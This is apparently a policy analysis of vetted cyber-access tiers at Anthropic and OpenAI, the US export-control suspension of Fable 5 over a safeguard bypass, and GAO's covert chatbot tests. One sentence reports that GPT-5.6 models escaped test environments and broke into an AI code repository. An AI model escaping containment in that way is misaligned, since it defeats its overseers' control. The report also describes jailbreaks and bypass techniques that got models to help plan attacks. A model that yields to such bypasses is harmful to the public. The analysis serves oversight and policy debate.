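Anthropic also ran a separate Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams access to its Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. On 6 October it merged the two programmes and opened Mythos 5.1 to applicants at every level, as CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports.

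In February, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, an application process with automated identity checks, and later added higher levels for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and has two tiers, Blue and Red. GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for ordinary users and most Blue members, and OpenAI reduces its refusals only for organizations approved for Red. On 5 November, OpenAI also released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, to some Red customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the other Red customers should get it within weeks.

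The table summarizes the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and on the Daybreak help page of OpenAI.

| Level | Who can apply | Main checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Identity or business registration; description of the work; multi-factor login | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
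| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Evidence of an established testing team; background checks; company-controlled devices | Penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies, governments | Identity; planned defensive work | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models |
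| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses | Security capabilities; planned work | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and its successors; GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | Businesses approved for Red | Separate approval; verified security setup | A specialist model for finding and exploiting flaws |

Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though it says high demand is delaying Red Team replies. It publishes limits on users per organization but not its total membership. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) puts the last public count, from June, at more than 200 companies and governments. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

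Both companies continue to supervise members after approving them. Anthropic requires members without an existing exemption to let it retain their data, and by default it has people review automated warnings. Its bans on extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data apply at every level. OpenAI keeps some safeguards on for Red members, and the reduced refusals stay off until an administrator and then the user turn them on.

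### What an identity check adds

Suppose 1,000 people send the same request for an exploit. Of these, 800 are professional testers with permission and 200 are attackers. The developer's check approves 80% of the testers and 1% of the attackers.

| | Testers | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 640 | 2 |
| Not approved | 160 | 198 |

Before the check, the odds that a sender was an attacker were 1 to 4. Among approved senders they are 1 to 320, although every message is identical. Approval has a likelihood ratio of 1/80 (0.01 ÷ 0.8), which is far stronger evidence than a classifier could get from the wording. The check also makes it easier to justify blocking everyone else, because most of the people who weren't approved are attackers. However, this would block 160 honest testers, and the model will still help the two attackers who were approved.

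The GTG-1002 attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms. To get Red Team Access today, a small testing firm without an industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognized certificates, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. These requirements would stop most people who are willing to do no more than lie in a prompt, but probably not an intelligence service, which could set up a front company or buy a real one.

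Some of the evidence also shows skill better than it shows honesty. A larger testing firm can qualify with one recent credit for discovering a catalogued vulnerability. One ShinyHunters attacker claimed bug bounties from two companies they had also extorted, and would have had a good record to show.

The check mostly covers the person, not the particular job. When they apply, in-house red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic's terms don't require them to submit each approval. If an approved tester attacks a network without permission, the request may look exactly like their legitimate work, so the original problem remains on a smaller scale.

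Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested how much each access level allows by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage hacking challenges, five times each. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

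The last result, 68%, is practically the same as the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports for Opus 5.5 with no safeguards. Red Team members therefore face almost no barrier to attacks like these during the conversation, and preventing misuse depends almost entirely on vetting and later monitoring. The tier is meant to give members this access, but a mistake in the vetting could do serious harm.

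The four successes with Defense Access are harder to judge. They could all come from one easy challenge, or the safeguards for this level could miss some attacks of every kind. The difference matters because an individual can get Defense Access with an identity document, a selfie and a description of their work.

### Stolen accounts and insiders

A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, and its misuse is harder to spot because the owner's normal work resembles an attack.

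Both companies have therefore tightened their login rules. Anthropic requires Defense members to replace API keys at least every seven days and will stop accepting long-lived keys on 15 December 2026. Its console already requires the two higher tiers to turn keys off completely. OpenAI requires individual members to log in with hardware-backed passkeys, physical devices that a thief can't copy remotely, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. For GPT-6 Cyber, API requests must also come from a listed internet address.

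The seven-day rule would have cut short the ShinyHunters affiliates' three-week use of a stolen key, but not their three-hour break-in.

Better logins don't prevent misuse by an employee who already has access. Anthropic requires background checks for Red Team and Specialized Access but not for Defense Access, which has no default limit on users. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access automatically covers everyone in the organization, so a small company can't restrict it to the people who do security work. Larger customers can assign it by role.

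Vetting a person also doesn't guarantee that the model will do only what that person is authorized to do. An honest tester with permission to attack one network may use an agent that also enters another. During the summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models escaped from test environments and broke into part of a major online repository of AI code. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of that incident and added monitoring to detect when the model breaks rules.

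OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Neither company's programme terms give the number of members removed or approved accounts stolen. Anthropic's September threat report contains no Mythos cases, but its reporting period ended before the company opened Mythos to individual applicants, so it provides little evidence about the current programme.

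### Who is left out

Katie Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most organizations needing AI's help would never qualify for Mythos. She was right at the time, when the programme was invitation-only. The October terms address part of her complaint by letting open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters and independent researchers apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.1.

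Independent researchers still can't apply for exploit development, because Anthropic and OpenAI both limit their offensive tiers to organizations. A researcher working alone who wants to prove that a flaw is dangerous may therefore have to do it without the best models. Some researchers also complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to TechCrunch as cited by The Vanguard USA. Their complaint is strongest for tasks that those open-weight models can already do, because limits on those tasks restrict only people who follow the rules.

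Automated checks can also wrongly reject people. In the forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher described passing OpenAI's identity check and still being told that the account might be ineligible. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly. The researcher also said that OpenAI's support staff had no way to escalate the case. One complaint doesn't show how common such errors are.

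A small hospital with no security staff might pass an identity check but would have nobody to use the model. Anthropic offers such customers results without direct access. Since August, companies on its Enterprise plan have been able to get a Mythos 5 scan of a codebase, which returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes that a person must approve, but they can't prompt Mythos themselves. Anthropic describes this as scanning "code you own", though its announcement doesn't explain how it checks ownership, and anyone can copy an open-source project. Security firms can also apply to use Claude on behalf of clients, who receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

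Defenders outside the United States depend on American politics as well as on the companies. The June order barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5, and US organizations got it back first. The Next Web (2026) writes that Europe's access to Mythos "took a standoff to arrange". Foreign organizations can join, and the Financial Times reported in June that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had access. But Anthropic now reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government, so testers for a European power grid may need US government approval to use the least restricted version.

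The companies also gain power over the security industry. Axios reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The launch partners included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which sell security products, and their competitors had to wait. Axios says selective access also lets developers make money from models they consider too dangerous to release openly. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply to the same company after seven days.

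A developer that can see the traffic has some advantages in making these decisions, but it still has a commercial conflict of interest. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also set the admission rules or hear appeals, which would help a competitor or a foreign defender more than another access tier would.

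### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, by Anthropic's count. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added about 5,500 by October. The partners' figure comes from only 33 reports, and the organizations categorized their findings differently. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but the survey can support that estimate only if the partners it left out are similar to those it covered.

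Repairs lag far behind. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches so far, about 7% of the number of flaws. More than 7% of the flaws may have been fixed, since one patch can fix several.

Anthropic publishes more detail on the flaws it finds itself. These findings come from its own staff and contractors, not from vetted customers, but they show where the work gets stuck. On the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains, the figures for 2 November were:

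| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Some reports were only days old, so that share should rise. The reports also include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without outside review, some of which may be false alarms. Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report, and several maintainers have told the company they are badly short of capacity.

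More access to models won't solve that shortage and could make it worse by adding to the queue. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, but credits mainly help projects that already have people to use them, as The Next Web observes.

Large companies with paid staff seem to do better. Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Mythos Preview also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. These are selected successes, reported by the company that supplied the model.

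OpenAI's best-known results also come from its own researchers. They used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity, and to develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, writes that all of these flaws have been patched. CNA reports only that Mozilla has begun releasing fixes and that OpenAI has sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. CNA's version seems more likely because repairs have been slow elsewhere.

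Independent data are consistent with the claim that AI is uncovering more flaws, but they can't isolate the effect of vetted access. Epoch AI, a research organization, found a spike in vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 major software companies and projects. It says easier discovery is almost certainly part of the explanation but may not be all of it.

A better test would give the same partners the same code twice, once with Mythos and once with a public model, and count the flaws they repaired each time. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported such a comparison. In Anthropic's own test, Opus 5, which anyone can now use, roughly matched the Mythos models at finding flaws, so it might have been able to find many of the 129,000 flaws.

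## What do governments do when a bypass raises a security concern?

The order that cut off Mythos 5's foreign users in June was an export control, a rule that requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments mostly use these rules for weapons and for items with both civilian and military uses. Congress had passed no law on when to approve or recall an AI model, so officials who wanted to act on the Amazon finding had to use a power written for other purposes.

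### What the order barred

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most US export controls. It can send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Anthropic received one on 12 June. Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

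HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending Fable 5 or Mythos 5 out of the United States, moving either model between or within foreign countries, or releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. The requirement would last until BIS changed or withdrew it in another letter.

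Releasing technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as a "deemed export". If an engineer in Seattle gives controlled blueprints to a colleague who is a French citizen, the law treats this as a shipment to France, because the colleague could take the knowledge home. The term "foreign person" includes someone on a temporary work visa, but not US citizens or permanent residents. Anthropic says the order covered its foreign employees.

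Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Checking nationality at sign-up would have missed the many people who reach Claude through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warns that a business could make a deemed export if its foreign employees or contractors used a controlled model, even indirectly through an automated tool. Anthropic would have had to rely on its business customers to know who was behind each request.

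### Is an answer an export?

Harvard Law Review doubts that Commerce had the authority to restrict foreign users inside the country. Only a "release" of technology or source code can be a deemed export, and a person who uses Fable 5 seems to get neither. They send a prompt and receive text, but never see the source code or the weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. On that reading, using Fable 5 is also using a service.

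Commerce could reply that enough of a model's answers amount to a copy of it. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has accused foreign companies of doing this. The essay responds by comparing chats to ordinary software. The deemed export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code count as a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat count as one.

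The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has also suggested that an answer could count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop something the rules already restrict. This argument fits officials' concerns in June better than the one about distillation, since they feared what Fable 5 would tell people, not that someone would copy it. But the letter named the two models and didn't mention particular kinds of answer.

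The rule that Commerce cited is also an odd choice, because it concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. Commerce also relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. According to HEAL Security, Commerce had never before used that provision against a commercially available AI model.

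Not every lawyer shares these doubts. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes one reading in which the government used a very broad authority quickly, as the system was designed to allow. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide who is right. The order had a stronger legal basis for foreign employees who handle the weights, because giving someone the weights probably is a release.

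### How officials decided

News outlets broadly agree on how the decision came about, but much of the detail comes from unnamed sources. Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves* reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told Anthropic's leaders on the Friday to take down the new models that day or face a ban on foreign users. President Trump approved the ban and asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to help deal with the situation.

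Some officials were frustrated that they couldn't get Dario Amodei on the phone immediately, though a source close to Anthropic said the company was in touch within 15 minutes and Amodei was on the phone within an hour. The letter came only about a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent, and Anthropic says it contained no specific details of the security concern. David Sacks, rather than the department that issued the order, gave the fullest public explanation in a post on X.

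### The case for acting first

Officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model within days of its release, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The underlying model was powerful. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* reports that a Mythos model found flaws in highly sensitive systems during a test with US intelligence agencies. In Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, a speaker described Chinese state hackers already working their way into American power and water systems and asked listeners to imagine them with such a model.

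Centre Law Group gives the legal version of the argument, which is to stop the deemed export first and settle the technical merits later. Users can make up for a few lost days of access, but nobody can recall an exploit once an attacker has it.

Suppose officials thought there was a 5% chance that the bypass was as dangerous as they feared. Suspending the model for a day would be worthwhile if a day of attacks through the bypass would do more than 20 times (1 ÷ 0.05) as much damage as a day without the model. Officials who had just heard from the NSA that someone could remove the guardrails might easily have believed the attacks would be that damaging. This is a good argument for suspending a model for a few days while experts examine the report.

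The argument weakens as reassuring evidence comes in. If tests on other models reduced the chance to 0.5%, the damage would have to be 200 times as great. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, but the order had no expiry date, so nothing in it required the government to reconsider as the evidence changed.

An export control was also poorly suited to stopping a bypass. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Fable 5 would have stayed available to Americans with its safeguards unrepaired, and a foreign spy could have used it through a stolen American account. The order cut off the bypass only because Anthropic couldn't comply without turning the model off for everyone. The Amazon finding doesn't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, since that model had fewer safeguards to bypass and only selected partners could use it. Officials may have had separate worries about Mythos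 5's foreign partners.

### The objections

Security professionals published an open letter, "Free Fable", on 15 June. CyberScoop reported dozens of signatories that week. HEAL Security reported more than 80, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, in an undated article from around mid-June. Other counts reach about 100.

The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "are not uniquely good", and that the order didn't cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar help. This is a strong objection to singling out one company, because a rule meant to contain a capability should cover every model that has it. But Anthropic itself wrote on 30 June that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws "more effectively than any other model". If that is right, officials had some reason to treat Mythos 5 differently, though not to restrict Fable 5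 over bugs that weaker models could also find.

Moussouris compared the order with an earlier export control that went wrong. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among the United States and dozens of other countries on exports of weapons and dual-use technology. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software". Writing for Luta Security, Moussouris says the wording was so broad that it accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed a licence to send that company the details. Moussouris served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the agreement and won exemptions for defensive work.

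The comparison is fair in that both controls restricted defenders who do the same things as attackers. But the 2013 controls covered a whole category of software in many countries and took years to correct, while the June order named two products and ended within three weeks. Officials could also have drawn on Wassenaar and tried an exemption for defence. That would have been hard to apply to Fable 5, because Anthropic could not verify its users' intentions, just as it could not verify their nationality. It would have been much easier for Mythos 5, whose partners Anthropic already knew, and the government did something similar when it restored access for a set of US organizations on 26 June.

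Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that regulations have unintended consequences when too few experts advise on how much defence looks like offence. She sits on one of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees, so the department had access to at least one such expert.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, accepted that limits on exporting frontier models may sometimes be justified but questioned the motive for this one. He told CyberScoop that the administration had repeatedly been willing to weaken other export controls while "making no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic". Amodei and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, had clashed earlier in the year over Anthropic's attempts to limit military use of its products, which led to several lawsuits. Hindustan Times also reports that some officials wanted any settlement to include an admission, unrelated to whether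 the safeguards work, that Anthropic could have handled the release and its communication with the White House better.

On the other hand, the warning came from Amazon, which has a large stake in Anthropic's success, and the government lifted the controls after Anthropic repaired the bypass. The public evidence isn't enough to establish the motive. If Commerce had published its criteria and reasons, outsiders could have checked them. That is a large part of the argument for the fixed rules that Warner wants Congress to pass.

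In its statement on the evening of the order, Anthropic also called for a law that would let the government block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, gives some support to the premise of this warning, noting that NIST and others have found that no AI system can be fully secured. A workable law would therefore need a threshold for how serious a jailbreak must be, which the new severity scales might provide. Anthropic has an interest in where that threshold is set, since a high one would have kept Fable 5 on sale.

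### CAISI's tests and Anthropic's commitments

CAISI and the bureau that issued the order are both part of the Commerce Department. CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before the controls ended. The agency evaluates models in cooperation with their developers and has no power to license models. Rozen and Godoy report in *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that the administration expanded a programme giving the government access to unreleased models to include Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft.

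Anthropic reports that CAISI praised both the old and the repaired safeguards. The praise for the old ones is more surprising because, if the account is accurate, one part of the Commerce Department praised safeguards whose failure another part had treated as a national security emergency. Both could be right, since strong safeguards can still have a narrow gap, but then a gap alone isn't enough to justify a recall. The public knows CAISI's verdict through Anthropic, the company it was testing, without any scores or measure of how much the repair helped.

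When the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments:

1. Give selected government partners early access to models that materially advance national security capabilities, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers.
2. Notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and misuse, share the repairs for independent testing, and send it threat reports before publication.
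3. Provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint research.
4. Work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Some of this was already happening before the launch, when the US government helped to red-team Fable 5's safeguards, but it didn't prevent the events of June. The second commitment probably addresses those events best. If Anthropic had sent officials an early technical assessment of the Amazon finding, they might not have formed their first impression from a call with Amazon's chief executive. But Anthropic's post includes no promise from the government in return, such as showing a developer the evidence against its model or reviewing a suspension by a fixed date.

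### The executive order of 2 June

Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI ten days before the export-control letter. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a framework for frontier models. The order calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities, after which the director of the NSA decides which ones are "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to pick those partners. The access period therefore comes before even a limited programme like Glasswing begins,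 although Hindustan Times describes it as 30 days before public release.

The framework is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licence for releasing an AI model. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on two models. This doesn't formally contradict the order, because the clause limits only its own section and the export rules rest on a separate statute, but the effect would probably have seemed much the same to Anthropic's customers.

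Fable 5 came out a week after the order, before the framework was due. A finished framework might not have helped much, because it covers capabilities before release, and the Amazon bypass was a weakness in safeguards that researchers found after release. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks or specify whether the NSA should judge a model with its safeguards on. That choice would matter a lot for Fable 5, which differs from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards.

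The order also required the Treasury Secretary to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, together with the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and companies that volunteer. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate searches for software vulnerabilities, confirm that the flaws are real, and set priorities for repairing them and distributing patches. This could help maintainers who already receive more reports than they can handle. If three companies scan the same program, its maintainers could receive one checked report instead of three. However, some companies may hesitate to share unpatched flaws with a body that includes the NSA, which also breaks into foreign systems.

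The clearinghouse handles flaws in software, not in safeguards. If someone used "fix this code" to find an unknown vulnerability in a popular program, the clearinghouse could help get the program patched, but the order doesn't make any agency responsible for judging how serious the bypass was.

Two smaller provisions address misuse and defence. The Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, whether or not they bypassed a safeguard to do it. CISA must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organizations are the least likely to qualify for a developer's vetted access.

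### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, GAO investigators tried to get plans for physical attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the developers. The tests didn't involve code generation, so they provide little evidence about repair requests. They are still a useful comparison with June because in both cases a government body learned that people could get past the safeguards.

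MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* explains that GAO chose the platforms using survey and web traffic data. GAO randomly assigned two to a scenario involving an explosive device and mass casualties, and two to a scenario involving an attack on the electricity grid. The investigators combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience to assemble plans, which they checked through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

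In tests described in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, all four chatbots produced information that could help an attacker, each in under 12 hours. Safeguards triggered on every platform, but common bypass techniques got past them. GAO doesn't publish the prompts or reveal which chatbot gave which answers.

GAO conceded to Anthropic that the tests captured one moment and involved too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the platforms. The small number of trials makes it hard to estimate how often such attempts succeed. But one success on each platform is enough to establish that a bypass existed, so the number matters much less for the claim by GAO's Kevin Walsh, in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies".

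It is harder to tell how much the chatbots added. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the chatbots put it together within hours instead of weeks or months. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over ordinary internet searches. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring the speed advantage was outside the investigation's scope. No second group of investigators worked from a search engine alone, so the claim about weeks or months is an estimate and the capability gain remains unknown. The chatbots also made errors, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event.

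The companies said they had strengthened their safeguards since the spring. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the reviewed responses on GPT-6 Astra and reported generally more refusals and safer answers. Nobody outside the company has verified this retest, which used only the old requests.

The tests also showed a little about how the companies monitor use. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't determine whether the removals were safety measures or errors. A real attacker could have copied the answers before the suspension or the removals.

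Anthropic had trouble getting enough detail to act on, as it had in June. In an October letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, the company asked GAO for more information so it could reproduce the results and perhaps improve its safeguards. GAO has good reason to keep working bypasses out of a public report, but a developer needs to reproduce a bypass to repair it reliably. Sharing the full transcripts privately with each company would solve most of the problem.

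The political response has been much slower than in June. GAO can investigate and report but can't order a company to withdraw a product, so it planned to send copies of its report to congressional committees. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the tests and is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans an early hearing on AI risks. GAO published a separate report on cyberattacks and defence, *AI and Cybersecurity*, on 20 November.

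Four chatbots that helped plan violent attacks stayed online, but everyone lost access to Fable 5 over a patch for some mostly easy flaws. This was partly because officials' fears about Fable 5's underlying abilities went far beyond the patch. It also mattered who heard about the bypass first. Amazon's finding went directly to a cabinet secretary, and another department could act on it within a day.

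### Powers in Europe, Britain and California

The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model and request that the developer reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply. A bypass alone could start this process if it pointed to a serious risk across the EU, but a narrow one with little demonstrated harm probably wouldn't lead to a recall. The Commission can also hold a structured dialogue with the developer first, which would give both sides more than the 90 minutes Anthropic describes.

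These powers took effect a month after Fable 5 returned, so the Commission couldn't have used them in June. It was then concerned about access for Europeans. According to HEAL Security, it warned that the American controls "should not be discriminatory".

UK AISI looks for bypasses itself but has no legal power to block a release or insist on testing a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 while the institute was still improving its jailbreak. When UK AISI finds a bypass, it can warn the developer and publish its findings, as it has done several times, but the developer decides what to do next.

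California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. An incident mostly has to involve actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way, so a developer wouldn't normally have to report a bypass that hurt nobody. A bypass might still help show that the developer hadn't followed its published plan. The state can seek a fine for that, but the law doesn't let it take a model offline.
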